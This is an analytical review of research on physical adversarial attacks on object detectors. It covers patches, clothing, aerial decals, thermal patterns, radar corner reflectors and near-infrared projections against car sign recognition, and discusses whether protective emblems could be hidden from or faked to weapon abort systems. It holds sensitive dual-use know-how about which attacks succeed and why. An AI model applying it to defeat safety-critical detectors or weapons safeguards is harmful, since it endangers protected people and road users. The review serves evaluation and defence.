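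Natural-looking patches, such as pictures of dogs, often escaped the filters. They were also weaker, and average precision stayed above 70 per cent even with no defence. Zheng and colleagues found that these patches contained about as much fine detail as the others, and concluded that the filters missed them because they were unlike the patches in the training data. Retraining three of the defences on more varied patches raised average precision by about 15 points.

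These results assume that the attacker ignores the defence. An adaptive attack takes the defence into account when calculating the patch. For example, a smoother patch can easily bypass a filter that looks for abrupt detail. Zheng and colleagues found that adaptive attacks defeated several defences but had little effect on PAD, which uses a large model whose slopes are hard to calculate. This is weak evidence that PAD is secure, since many defences for classifiers also seemed strong until attackers found a way round the same difficulty.

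Some defences have a mathematical guarantee, but it covers only a limited number of patches of limited size. An opponent using paint could exceed those limits. One guaranteed defence that Zheng and colleagues tested checks every position a patch could occupy, so its computing time grows exponentially with the number of patches. Both guaranteed defences they tested scored about 70 per cent, less than the best filters scored against the same attack.

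Enlarging a patch can be enough to defeat a defence. Zhang and colleagues tested FNC, a defence that limits a detector's internal values. Against a patch of the usual size designed to defeat it, FNC kept average precision above 53 per cent, compared with 37 per cent for an undefended detector. The advantage disappeared when they made the patch one and a half times as wide and high, so they then tried clothing, which covers most of the body.

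The researchers made four outfits. Three were each computed against a different version of Faster R-CNN: the undefended detector, one trained on faint attacks of up to 4/255, and one with FNC. The fourth was computed against all three versions together. The table gives the percentage of video frames in which each version failed to detect the wearer.

| Defence in use | Outfit for undefended detector | Outfit for adversarially trained detector | Outfit for FNC | Outfit for all three |
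|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.1 | 68.0 | 78.1 | 96.1 |
| Adversarial training | 5.5 | 76.6 | 7.8 | 64.8 |
| FNC (limits internal values) | 95.3 | 46.9 | 99.2 | 98.4 |
| APE (limits values in suspect areas) | 92.2 | 65.6 | 75.0 | 94.5 |
| LGS (smooths abrupt detail) | 28.1 | 78.9 | 13.3 | 82.8 |
| IDBD (masks busy areas) | 25.0 | 50.8 | 56.3 | 69.5 |
| Jedi (repaints busy areas) | 78.9 | 83.6 | 96.9 | 87.5 |
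| UDF (adds a protective frame) | 72.7 | 71.1 | 33.6 | 81.3 |
| SAC (finds and removes patches) | 96.1 | 68.0 | 78.1 | 96.1 |
| NAPGuard (finds patches) | 96.1 | 68.0 | 78.1 | 96.1 |

Adversarial training appeared to work very well against the first outfit but failed against the one designed to defeat it. The fourth outfit defeated all nine defences, although the attackers had used only two of them in its design. SAC and NAPGuard made no difference with any outfit, presumably because they did not recognise whole garments as patches. Averaged over all viewing angles, the fourth outfit's success rate fell with distance against most of the defences, but it stayed above 20 per cent at every distance tested.

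The adversarial training in this test had prepared the detector only for faint changes to the whole image. *PBCAT* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) trained detectors on patches as well. Its program places a square at random on an object and divides it into 64 smaller squares. It keeps the half with the largest gradients and changes the pixels there by up to 64/255, and the rest of the image by up to 4/255. Both kinds of change were necessary, because a detector trained on patches alone scored only 1.6 per cent against one type of adversarial clothing.

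With the full method, Faster R-CNN's average precision under a patch attack rose from 37 to 78 per cent. Against two kinds of clothing, it rose from almost zero to 60 and 56 per cent. In each case the attacker had full knowledge of the trained detector and computed the pattern against it. None of the ten defences without adversarial training scored above 6 per cent against the clothing. On clean pedestrian photographs, average precision fell only slightly, from 96.2 to 95.4 per cent. The benefit varied with the detector. A newer design, DN-DETR, reached 57 per cent against one kind of clothing but only 17 per cent against the other.

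The only physical evidence for this method is four videos of people in adversarial clothing made by other researchers. The trained detector found the wearers in most frames. Li and colleagues argue that digital tests are enough, because printing only makes an attack weaker, but the results for Jedi in Zhang and colleagues' experiment suggest that printing can also change a pattern in ways that weaken the defence. Jedi was the best of the nine defences against a digital version of the fourth outfit, but four others did better against the real clothes.

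### Why published success rates are not comparable

Researchers measure an attack's success in different ways. Zhang and colleagues counted a detection only if the area shared by the detector's box and the person's true box was more than half of the total area the two covered. An attack therefore counted as successful even if the detector found the person but drew the box badly. This measure can overstate the danger, because an abort function that placed a cross slightly to one side of its true position would still cancel the strike. Biton and colleagues measured the drop in the detector's confidence, which may be large without taking confidence below the threshold for reporting an object.

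The studies also use different baselines. Yan and colleagues and Bagley and colleagues treated the detector's output on clean images as 100 per cent correct, which leaves out objects it would have missed anyway. Yuan and Zhang subtracted the failures that occurred without a patch. The choice of baseline can matter a great deal, since YOLOv3's average precision for Liang and colleagues' car without adversarial paint was only 45 per cent from an elevation angle of 60 degrees.

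An average success rate also depends on which positions the experimenter includes. In Yuan and Zhang's test of printed patches, a researcher who photographed the patches only from the front and within 3 metres would report a success rate of just over 60 per cent, while one who stayed more than 3 metres away would report less than 25 per cent. Readers usually don't learn about failed tests, although Bagley and colleagues did mention the poor results they left out.

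Even an accurate success rate per frame doesn't give the chance of hiding an object throughout an approach. Suppose that an attack succeeds in 96 per cent of frames and that a weapon aborts after a single detection. If each frame were an independent trial, the chance of the object going undetected for 30 frames would be 0.96 to the power of 30, or about 29 per cent. But successive frames are nearly identical, and the attack's failures may all come from one angle, such as the wearer's side. A weapon approaching from the front might then never detect the object, while one approaching from the side would detect it at once. A useful test of an abort function would measure the share of complete approaches in which the detector missed the emblem until it was too late to turn away, but none of these experiments measured that for any object.

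## Tests from the air and with thermal and radar sensors

In the recent experiments with printed patches, clothing and painted cars, the camera was nearly always within 15 metres of the object and often level with it. A weapon's sensor usually points down at its target from much further away and approaches it fast.

In images from the camera in the earlier examples, a two-metre square on a roof is about six pixels across. If those images are taken from 500 metres, the square grows to 11 pixels at 250 metres and 23 at 125 metres. A missile flying at 250 metres a second gets from 500 metres to 125 metres in 1.5 seconds. A pattern on the roof would have to fool the software at all of these sizes, although most of its detail is too fine for the camera to resolve at 500 metres.

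A sign on a flat roof looks half as long in one direction from 60 degrees off the vertical as it does from directly above. Haze reduces the contrast between light and dark areas. Some seekers form their images from heat or radar echoes, so they do not register colour.

### Cars filmed from 40 and 60 metres

Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, compare simulated and outdoor attacks on a detector that finds cars from above. Their outdoor results come from *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* by Du, Chen and colleagues (2021), which they cite in the caption of their results table. All eleven scores and the video frame totals are the same in both papers. The two papers therefore provide one outdoor experiment, from 2021, and two sets of simulations that used almost the same method.

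Both teams attacked the detector YOLOv3, which they had trained further on aerial photographs of cars, and they had full knowledge of how it worked. One layout was a single patch, 1.19 by 0.84 metres, on the car's roof. Another was three strips on the ground around the car, each 3.2 by 0.2 metres. Woo and Lee also simulated a version with strips on only two sides.

YOLOv3 gives each candidate box an objectness score, which is its confidence that the box holds an object of any kind. In simulation, Du and colleagues compared each car's score without a patch, s, to its score with one, s′, and averaged (s − s′)/s over all the cars. They call this the average objectness reduction rate. If a patch lowers a score from 0.9 to 0.18, the reduction is 80 per cent. This method doesn't work outdoors, because no frame with the patch has an otherwise identical frame without it. For the outdoor tests, they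 divided a car's average score with the patch by its average score without it. This objectness score ratio is low when the attack is strong.

The table shows Woo and Lee's simulated results for the side street, in per cent. Without a patch, the detector's average precision was 56.2 per cent.

| Layout | Score reduction, computed pattern | Score reduction, random pattern | Average precision, computed pattern | Average precision, random pattern |
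|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the roof | 72.6 | 29.1 | 6.0 | 20.0 |
| Around the car | 85.5 | 20.7 | 7.5 | 27.3 |
| On two sides | 67.4 | 15.7 | 10.9 | 39.7 |

Woo and Lee consider the strips around the car the best layout in simulation because they lowered the scores most. The roof patch reduced average precision slightly more. Even a random pattern on the roof cut average precision from 56.2 to 20.0 per cent, so covering part of the car accounts for much of the roof patch's effect.

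For the outdoor test, Du and colleagues printed the patches on coated paper and filmed three cars. They filmed a side street from a tenth floor, about 40 metres up, and a car park from a drone at 60 metres. The table gives the objectness score ratio.

| Place | Car | Conditions | Patch on the roof | Strips around the car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Side street, 40 m | Grey | Sun, parked | 0.251 | 0.429 |
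| Side street, 40 m | Grey | Shade, parked | 0.255 | not tested |
| Side street, 40 m | Grey | Sun and shade, moving | 0.343 | not tested |
| Side street, 40 m | White | Sun, parked | 0.285 | 0.748 |
| Side street, 40 m | White | Shade, parked | 0.197 | not tested |
| Side street, 40 m | White | Sun and shade, moving | 0.286 | not tested |
| Car park, 60 m | Grey | Sun, parked | 0.509 | not tested |
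| Car park, 60 m | White | Sun, parked | 0.746 | not tested |
| Car park, 60 m | Blue | Shade, parked | 0.208 | not tested |

In both direct comparisons, the roof patch was more effective than the strips. Woo and Lee suggest that small errors in placing the strips weaken them, whereas a roof patch stays in position and moves with the car. This is plausible, but neither team tested it, and there were only two comparisons.

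In Du and colleagues' simulation, roof patches lowered scores by 71 per cent in the side street and 88 per cent in the car park. Outdoors, the order was reversed for the grey and white cars in the sun, which kept about twice as much of their score or more in the car park as in the side street. The extra 20 metres may be the reason, but the patches and the cameras differed too.

A detector may still report a car after a patch lowers its score. The unpatched cars in Du and colleagues' example photographs scored above 0.9. A ratio of 0.746 would reduce a score of 0.9 to about 0.67, still above a reporting threshold of 0.5, while a ratio of 0.25 would reduce it to about 0.23. The outdoor test had no random patch for comparison, so it is unclear how much of the effect came from the computed pattern.

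Even without a patch, simulated rain, fog, snow and changes of light and season cut the detector's average precision from 56.2 to 34.2 per cent. Both papers conclude that attackers gain nothing by including such weather when they compute a patch. The score reductions support this conclusion, but Woo and Lee's average precision figures are evidence against it. In all six of their comparisons, the detector did worse against the patches computed with weather. With strips around the car, for instance, its average precision was 4.9 instead of 7.5 per cent. The outdoor test used only patches computed without weather.

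### Patches that failed from higher up

The first aerial studies were digital. In *Adversarial Patch Camouflage against Aerial Detection* (2020), Adhikari, den Hollander and colleagues, a Dutch team that included the defence ministry, pasted patches on aircraft in satellite images. A patch that filled only 1 per cent of the box round an aircraft cut YOLOv2's average precision to 37.8 per cent, compared with 94.0 per cent for random noise of the same size. A larger patch beside the aircraft had much less effect (83.3 against 99.0 per cent), and so did a less colourful version of the small patch. The result for the less colourful patch suggests that haze, which mutes colours, would weaken such attacks. The team also mentions earlier work by Aurdal and colleagues, whose patches made a classifier label a military ship as civilian. *CBA* (2023) still described physical attacks on aerial detectors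 as scarce.

The attack failed in the test that most closely resembled a weapon approaching its target. Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models*, computed patches for four versions of Faster R-CNN. The patches were meant to attract false detections and stop the detector from reporting real objects nearby. On stored aerial photographs of cars, the larger patch cut one version's average precision from 45 per cent to zero, while a random patch cut it to 27. The team, most of whom worked at the RAND Corporation, then had a drone film a Jeep in the Californian desert, mostly from about 120 metres, though in some shots it swooped down towards the vehicle. In 22 video sequences, the researchers did not find one frame in which a printed patch worked as intended.

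They suspect that the patches were the wrong size. One was designed to be 160 pixels wide in satellite images with 30 centimetres to a pixel, which corresponds to 48 metres, but the team printed it 1.2 metres wide. In a digital test, shrinking a patch to 89.5 per cent of its size removed its effect. When a missile is 500 metres from a roof and approaching at 250 metres a second, the roof's apparent size changes by about that much in a fifth of a second. Only one of the eight patches allowed for changes of scale, and it did no better than the others.

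Hartnett and colleagues conclude that the real threat from adversarial examples may be overstated. Their experiment supports this only for patches computed at the wrong scale and tested against detectors they had trained with limited resources. Du and colleagues, who filmed from about half the height, computed their patches at roughly the size they would appear in the image.

Even with the right scale, height can weaken an attack sharply. In *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) placed a two-metre decal on the roofs or cargo beds of three vehicles in a computer-generated city. They designed it for a view in which each camera pixel covers 5.6 centimetres, so the decal is 36 pixels across and each pixel averages a block of about seven by seven pattern elements.

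The team tested 11 models. Seven were segmentation models, which label every pixel instead of drawing boxes. The researchers had full knowledge of one of the models, and the table shows how often the decal made it fail on vehicles it had found without the decal. The camera pointed almost straight down.

| Height of camera | Attack success rate (share of images) |
|---|---|
| 19 to 30 m | 69.1% |
| 30 to 40 m | 18.2% |
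| 40 to 50 m | 6.7% |
| 50 to 63 m | 3.6% |

The viewing angle had a similar effect. Across all heights, the attack succeeded in 28.9 per cent of images taken within 10 degrees of the vertical and in none taken more than 60 degrees from it.

The decal hardly affected the four object detectors, even though the researchers also had full knowledge of one of them. The detectors missed 3 to 5 per cent of vehicles with the computed decal and 1 to 5 per cent with an ordinary design of the same size, so most of the misses were not due to the computed pattern.

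This decal could use only colours that the team had measured on its own printer, and it had to resemble an ordinary cargo marking. In a matched test with a smaller decal, limits of this kind reduced success against the segmentation model from 4.2 to 0.1 per cent. The decal also had to work on every vehicle from every position. It succeeded on only 10 of 24 images, while decals computed separately for each image succeeded on all 24. An attacker who knows which vehicle to hide and where the camera will be has a much easier task.

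The researchers also printed the decal for two toy cars and photographed them from distances equivalent to heights of 21 to 49 metres above real cars. The decal hid the car in none of 21 pairs of photographs. Even if the true success rate were 13.3 per cent, the chance of 21 failures in a row would be (1 − 0.133)²¹, or 5 per cent. The simulation had predicted a success rate of 12.1 per cent, so the test was too small to show whether printing weakened the attack. The test also can't show whether a full-size decal would work outdoors.

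These results do not apply directly to an emblem. A detector can still easily recognise a car from a height at which a two-metre patch on it has blurred. A two-metre cross would blur at the same height as a patch of that size beside it, so the detector would not have this advantage.

### Heat instead of colour

A thermal camera records the infrared radiation that objects give off because they are warm. A square metre of surface radiates a power of about ε × σ × T⁴, where T is the temperature in kelvins, σ is a constant, and ε is the emissivity, a number between 0 and 1 for how readily the surface radiates. Warming a surface from 27 to 37 degrees Celsius (300 to 310 kelvins) raises its radiation by 14 per cent. Lowering its emissivity from 0.95 to 0.80 cuts the radiation by 16 per cent, although the surface then reflects more heat from its surroundings.

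Two paints of different colours can have almost the same emissivity, so a pattern made with them disappears from the thermal image unless the sun has warmed the darker one more. The attacker has to create a pattern of warm and cool areas instead. *Thermal Topology Collapse* (2026) describes how researchers have done this. The first attacks used light bulbs or heating films, which need power and careful control. Later ones used hot and cold patches, and then blocks, curves and grids that need no power supply.

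Several of these attacks worked on real people. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images* (2026) describes a board of small bulbs that fooled a thermal pedestrian detector, and clothing with insulating material that fooled it from several angles. In *Unleashing the Representational Power of Fourier Shapes for Attacking Infrared Object Detection* (2026), specially shaped patches hid people better than earlier methods did, in both digital and physical tests. The paper also criticises earlier researchers for measuring success inconsistently.

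Fine patterns are hard to produce in heat. *AdvDyn* (2026) lists blurred edges and drifting temperatures among the obstacles for existing methods, and proposes a surface whose emissivity can change electronically to suit the scene. Turbulent air also distorts thermal images over long distances (*AirflowAttack*, 2026). These attacks show that thermal detectors are vulnerable to physical methods, but since most aimed to hide pedestrians, they don't show that a pattern on a roof would still work at a missile's range.

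### How radar forms an image

Synthetic aperture radar makes pictures with microwaves, so it works at night and through cloud and smoke. An aircraft or satellite sends out pulses as it moves and records the echoes. The delay of each echo gives the object's distance. An echo from an object r metres away returns after 2r/c seconds, where c is the speed of light, so a delay of 30 microseconds means the object is 4,500 metres away. The echo's phase, which is the point the wave has reached in its cycle, shifts predictably as the radar passes, and this shift gives the object's position along the flight path.

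A computer then combines the echoes from the whole stretch of flight into an image that is as sharp along the flight path as if a single antenna as long as that stretch had received them. Sharpness away from the flight path depends on the range of frequencies in the pulse. The smallest separation the radar can resolve in that direction is c/(2B), where c is the speed of light and B is the width of the frequency range. For the images described below, B is 591 megahertz, which gives a separation of about 25 centimetres.

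Brightness in a radar image depends on shape, angle and material. A flat metal plate that faces away from the radar reflects the pulse elsewhere and looks dark, while three plates that meet in a corner send it straight back and look bright. Coatings designed to absorb radar can make an object look darker, but ordinary paint has almost no effect because it is far thinner than the wavelength, which is about three centimetres here. The same is true of an adversarial pattern in coloured ink.

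Lemeire, Law and colleagues (2025), in *SAIPAS*, simulated an attack with metal corner reflectors placed on and around military vehicles. They calculated the echoes the reflectors would produce and added them to real radar images of ten types of vehicle from an American military collection of the 1990s. The target classifier labelled 99.6 per cent of test images correctly without reflectors, but with four reflectors in computed positions it mislabelled an average of 69.1 per cent of the images it had got right.

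Reflectors placed at random, still facing in four directions, fooled the classifier on only 7.4 per cent of images. The bright spots therefore had little effect unless the program chose their positions. Three reflectors placed by the program fooled the classifier on 40.7 per cent of images, and eight did so on 82.2 per cent. The attacker had to know the classifier fully but did not need to know the direction from which the radar would look. Reflectors positioned for this classifier also fooled another one, AlexNet, on 76.9 per cent of images, but transfer between other pairs of models was often weaker.

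Lemeire and colleagues state that all evaluations in their field are simulations and that nobody has demonstrated such an attack on a working radar system. Their own simulation omits echoes that bounce between a reflector and the vehicle. The old images also do not record absolute signal strength, so the team had to assume how bright a reflector would look. The attack changes the label of a vehicle centred in a small image, which is easier than hiding it from a detector that searches a wide area.

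The radar attacks of 2026 are no closer to a field test. *SRAW-Attack* (2026) distorts the finished image digitally. It also reports that the recognition models relied more on the background than on the target, much as a stop-sign detector had learned to rely on the pole. In *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attenuation Patch against SAR Object Detection*, Zhang, Qin and Wang (2026) attack a detector by weakening parts of the radar image. They see "strong potential for physical realization" through electronic jamming but do not demonstrate it.

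### Whether a second sensor helps

A weapon could carry both a visible-light camera and a thermal one, so that an attack on one might fail against the other. How much this helps an abort function depends first on how the software combines the two. Suppose a disguise hides an emblem from the visible-light camera in 80 per cent of approaches and from the thermal camera in 60 per cent, and the two failures are independent. If the weapon aborts when either camera detects the emblem, the disguise must hide it from both, which happens in 0.8 × 0.6 = 48 per cent of approaches. If the weapon aborts only when both cameras detect the emblem, hiding it from one is enough, and the disguise succeeds in 1 − 0.2 × 0.4 = 92 per cent of approaches.

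The opposite is true for false emblems. Under the first rule, an attacker can gain protection for an arms depot by fooling either camera, while the second rule requires fooling both. Adding a camera and choosing one of these rules is therefore not enough to improve resistance to both kinds of attack.

The failures may not be independent either, because researchers have built objects that attack both kinds of camera at once. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images* mentions that the group behind the board of bulbs extended it to fool visible and thermal detectors at the same time. *Physical Adversarial Attacks on AI Surveillance Systems* (Dela Cruz, Santos and Navarro, 2026) reviews further examples, including patches that work on both and clothing that the wearer can activate with heat. If one object defeated both cameras in the same 60 per cent of approaches,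 the second camera would reduce the attacker's success from 80 to 60 per cent, not to 48.

Fooling two separate detectors is also different from fooling one that merges the visible and thermal images before detecting objects. Dela Cruz and colleagues recommend testing the sensors as one system, and suggest that software could treat a disagreement between the two images as a warning. They infer this from the attacks and do not measure how well it works. A direct test would run the same disguised objects past each camera alone and then past the combined system. Until such a test is reported for emblems, the physical attacks on paired cameras are a reason not to assume that adding a second sensor solves the problem. A second sensor also can't confirm an emblem it doesn't detect, as when a radar scans a cross in ordinary paint.

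## Attacks on sign recognition in cars on sale

The researchers in the earlier sections mostly attacked detectors they had downloaded or trained themselves. Many new cars use a camera and software to recognise road signs and show them on the dashboard, and the makers do not publish how the software works. An attacker therefore normally has to use a transfer attack, as an army would against an enemy's weapon.

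### Tests on single cars

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports the first successful physical attack on a commercial recognition system. The attackers altered speed-limit signs in ways meant to be hard for people to notice, and the car consistently misread them in real driving. *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) describes another attack that worked on one car of an unnamed model.

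Some tests that involve a real car are weaker evidence than they seem. For *The Translucent Patch* (2020), researchers stuck a plain red patch on the front camera of a Tesla Model X, and the car stopped detecting a stop sign. The patch had no computed pattern, and the attacker had to touch the car to apply it. For *The Fluorescent Veil* (2024), researchers ran videos from a dashcam in a Tesla Model Y through research models on a computer. They did not test Tesla's own software.

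### Four car models and thirty combinations

In early 2025, *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, by Wang, Xie and colleagues, reported a broader test, with attacks on four car models. To protect the makers, they list five models without saying which one they did not test: the 2023 Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra and Mazda CX-30, and the 2024 Hyundai Tucson. Of the tested cars, which they call C1 to C4, C1 recognises only stop signs, C2 recognises both stop and speed-limit signs, and C3 and C4 recognise only speed-limit signs, which gives five functions to attack.

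The team chose three published hiding attacks that had already worked on models other than the ones they were computed for. Two were the sign attacks by Eykholt's and Zhao's groups, and the third came from *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles*. None of the groups had released their code, so the team rebuilt each attack from the published description and consulted the original researchers. It computed every attack once on each of two substitute models, YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN, for a stop sign and a 25 mph speed limit sign. With five functions, this made 30 combinations of attack, substitute model and function.

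The tests took place on the roof of a car park on sunny afternoons. The driver started about 50 metres from the sign and approached at 5 miles (8 kilometres) an hour, three times for each combination. The researchers counted an attack as successful only if the car failed to show the driver a stop sign before reaching it, or a speed limit on passing the sign. All the cars showed the unaltered signs in every run.

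The attack failed all three times in 28 of the 30 combinations and succeeded all three times in the other two, an overall success rate of 6.67 per cent. The original papers had reported transfer rates of 18.9, 46.1 and 89.8 per cent, an average of 51.6. The two successful attacks, Eykholt's computed on Faster R-CNN and Zhao's computed on YOLO v5, both hid the stop sign from car C2. The same car recognised the speed-limit sign despite all six patterns.

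The two averages measure different things, because the original papers generally counted video frames and Wang's team counted whole approaches. Three runs per combination are also too few to rule out much: three failures in a row exclude only a true success rate above about 63 per cent, since (1 − 0.63)³ is about 5 per cent. But if every attack had worked half the time, only about one combination in eight would have failed all three runs, whereas 28 out of 30 did.

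The rebuilt attacks may also have differed from the originals. The attack from *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles* failed on all four cars, and Wang and colleagues conclude that its earlier success on a car does not generalise. But their copy hid the sign from six research models in an average of only 35.7 per cent of frames, compared with 89.8 per cent in the original paper. The two papers did not test the same models, but a weaker copy could explain some of the failures on cars.

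### How the cars store a sign

Wang and colleagues then found that some of the cars store signs they have detected, which makes hiding attacks harder. They parked each car, held up an unaltered sign for one or three seconds and took it away. After 20, 40 or 60 seconds, they drove past the place where the sign had been. In every run, C2 kept the stop sign on its display until it had passed that place. C2, C3 and C4 all showed the speed limit as they passed. C1 stored nothing in any run.

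The team calls this design spatial memorisation. The software stores a sign's type and position as soon as it detects the sign, and deletes them only when the car passes that position. Ordinary tracking software, which follows an object from frame to frame, typically deletes a lost object within three seconds.

With this design, a hiding attack must succeed at every moment when the car could detect the sign, because a single detection is enough to put the sign on the display. An appearing attack needs to succeed only once. (The same would be true of an abort function that acts on a single detection.)

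### The every-moment and any-moment formulas

To calculate the effect, the team divided the approach into stretches just long enough for the car to register a sign. If the car can first detect the sign at distance d, travels at speed v and needs time t to register it, the number of stretches is

m = d / (v × t)

Let f₁, f₂ and so on be the attack's success rates in the stretches. The chance of success over the whole approach is then

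hiding attack: f₁ × f₂ × … × fₘ

appearing attack: 1 − (1 − f₁) × (1 − f₂) × … × (1 − fₘ)

Suppose an attack works in none of the frames in one stretch and in all of the frames in the next. The usual average over frames is 50 per cent. A hiding attack with these results always fails, because the car registers the sign in the first stretch, while an appearing attack always succeeds. If the attack instead works half the time in each of five stretches, its chance of success is 0.5⁵, or 3.1 per cent, for hiding and 96.9 per cent for appearing. With equal rates in each stretch, an appearing attack is always at least as likely to succeed as a hiding attack, because it has to work in only one stretch rather than all of them.

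Researchers usually measure success over fixed distances, such as every five metres, which do not match the distance a car covers while it registers a sign. The published formulas correct for this with an exponent. For example, a car travelling at 30 miles an hour covers 13.4 metres if it needs a full second to register a sign. Five metres is 0.37 of that distance, so the formula raises the success rate for those five metres to the power of 0.37.

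The formulas treat the stretches as independent and use the share of frames as the chance of success in each stretch. In practice, the outcomes may be correlated, for instance if an attack fools one car's detector at every distance and another's at none. In the example with five stretches, the chance of success could then be as high as 50 per cent for hiding and as low as 50 per cent for appearing.

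### What the revised measures did to earlier claims

Wang and colleagues printed the published stop-sign attacks, filmed them outdoors from up to 30 metres and ran research detectors on the videos. They then applied the formulas, averaging over speeds of 25 to 35 miles an hour and registration times of 0.05 to 1 second. The table gives the success rates in per cent. The transfer figures for hiding attacks are averages over six detectors, and the last column was calculated rather than observed in driving.

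| Attack | Attacker's knowledge | Share of frames | Share of approaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding, Eykholt and colleagues | White-box | 56.8 | 6.6 |
| Hiding, Zhao and colleagues | White-box | 87.1 | 45.1 |
| Hiding, *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles* | White-box | 47.5 | 5.2 |
| Hiding, Eykholt and colleagues | Transfer | 42.6 | 14.5 |
| Hiding, Zhao and colleagues | Transfer | 38.9 | 12.4 |
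| Hiding, *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles* | Transfer | 35.7 | 11.0 |
| Appearing, Zhao and colleagues | White-box | 29.1 | 87.6 |
| Appearing, Zhao and colleagues | Transfer | 31.7 | 64.2 |

The success rates of two of the three white-box hiding attacks fell to 6.6 per cent or less. Eykholt's pattern worked in almost every frame beyond 20 metres but in only 10 per cent of frames between 5 and 10 metres, so the detector would usually have found the sign at that range. The calculated success rate depends heavily on how long the car needs to register a sign. At 30 miles an hour, the formula gives this attack a success rate of about 15 per cent if the car needs one second and about 2 per cent if it needs half a second. The car tests showed that one second is enough, but not whether a shorter time would be.

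Two of the hiding attacks have a higher calculated rate in transfer than in the white-box test, which seems the opposite of what one would expect. Averaging over six models probably explains this. A single model that missed the sign at every distance would add almost 17 percentage points to the average, even if the attack failed completely on the other five.

In the white-box test, Zhao's hiding attack succeeded in three times the share of frames that the same group's appearing attack did, but the appearing attack succeeded on almost twice the share of approaches. The group's poster with separate patterns for long and short distances also looks less useful under the new measure, which counts successful approaches. When Wang and colleagues added this design to Eykholt's appearing attack, the share of successful frames rose from 67.6 to 82.8 per cent, but the share of successful approaches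 rose only from 98.2 to 100 per cent, because the simpler poster already worked somewhere on almost every approach.

### How much the stored detections explain

Wang and colleagues suggest that stored detections may be a major reason why the attacks failed on real cars. The calculated transfer rates for hiding average 12.6 per cent, not far from the 6.67 per cent they observed. But their car tests do not fit this explanation well. All six attacks on C1 failed although it does not store signs, and the only two successes were against the stop-sign function of C2, which does. At least on C1, the patterns must have failed for another reason, most likely because they did not transfer to its detector.

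The comparison also mixes two speeds, since the calculated rates are for 25 to 35 miles an hour and the cars drove at 5. A car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres at 5 miles an hour, and about four seconds at 30. If the car needs a second to register a sign and an attack works 90 per cent of the time in each second, the formula gives the attack a 10 per cent chance of hiding the sign for the whole approach at the lower speed and a 66 per cent chance at the higher one. The researchers chose the slow approach for safety, but it gave the cars more time to recognise the signs, so the same patterns might hide more signs on a road than they did in the car park.

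In a statement from the team's university, UC Irvine (2025), Wang said that stored detections make it "much easier than we expected" to fake a stop sign. But the 30 combinations were all hiding attacks, and the table's figures for appearing attacks come from research detectors.

### Posters that look like ordinary pictures

Two members of the team later took part in a test of appearing attacks on production cars. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, used a text-to-image model, which generates a picture from a written description. Their program can start from a real sign for a limit of 5 kilometres an hour and replace the number with a robot, for example. It then adjusts the model's inputs to minimise

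S + λ × average of max(0, T − c)²

Here c is the detector's confidence that a candidate box contains the sign, and T is the reporting threshold. The second term is zero once all the chosen boxes reach the threshold. S measures how far the picture departs from the description of the robot, and λ sets the balance between the two aims. In simulation, pictures made without the second term fooled a detector less than 1 per cent of the time.

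The researchers printed the pictures as posters 60 centimetres square. They drove two cars from leading brands past the posters, ten times for each scenario, with the poster either straight ahead or to one side. Someone in the back seat watched the display. Between runs they moved the car away to clear any stored sign. The cars displayed a limit of 5 kilometres an hour or a "children crossing" sign in 97 per cent of the runs, which is the rate that one failure in 30 runs would give. The test used only computed posters, so it doesn't show how often the cars would have misread an ordinary picture with similar colours and shape.

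Of 121 people, 21 per cent thought the posters contained a real sign of the kind the attackers wanted to imitate, compared with 90 per cent for genuine signs. Fewer than half, 41 per cent, thought such a poster was likely to appear in daily life, though only 12 per cent thought so of the posters by Zhao's group.

The attack exploits a difference in how people and detectors recognise signs. When Ma and colleagues left the word "STOP" out of their pictures, only 19 per cent of people's answers identified a stop sign, but the detector still reported one in 82 per cent of images. Its rate fell to 69 per cent when they left out the red colour and 62 per cent when they left out the octagonal shape. A red cross has no text to leave out, and a picture that kept its shape and colours would probably look like a red cross to people as well. A forger who wanted to fool only the software would therefore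 have to change the shape or the colours, which might make the attack less effective, though this is an inference from stop signs.

Filters meant to block adversarial patches gave little usable protection. The most effective, NutNet, let 44 per cent of the attacks through, and with it in place the detector found only 4 per cent of genuine signs.

The team also tested whether a false stop sign would make a simulated car stop. Its own poster stopped the car in all ten runs. An older poster by Zhao's group, also an appearing attack, did not stop it in any, because the detector recognised the poster only from close up, too late to affect the car's decision. An appearing attack therefore needs to succeed once, early enough to affect that decision, but the any-moment formula does not account for timing.

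Neither team tested both kinds of attack on the same cars, so stored detections may not fully explain the gap between the 97 per cent for appearing attacks and the 6.67 per cent for hiding attacks. Ma and colleagues used a newer method, different signs and possibly different car models, any of which could account for part of the gap.

### Patterns in infrared light

*Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that projects a pattern onto signs with an infrared lamp and a printed transparent film, which together cost less than $50. People cannot see the pattern, but many car cameras pick it up because they have no infrared filter. The team mounted a camera at the height of a car's rear-view mirror and drove towards the signs from 30 metres away, at 10 and 30 kilometres an hour. Research models misread or missed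 the signs in 79.8 to 99.4 per cent of frames.

The hiding attack worked in 79.8 per cent of frames at the lower speed and 85.7 per cent at the higher one. If a car stored any sign that it detected for a second, and the attack worked equally well at every distance, then by the every-moment formula it would succeed in about 9 per cent of approaches at the lower speed and 57 per cent at the higher one. Zimmer and colleagues told Mercedes, Tesla and the supplier Mobileye about their findings, but the experiments did not use any of those companies' recognition software. The car-park tests took place in at least 25,000 lux, but the lamp produced clear patterns only in light of up to 1,100 lux, so the attack is practical only at dusk, at night or indoors.

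### Attackers who can test on the product

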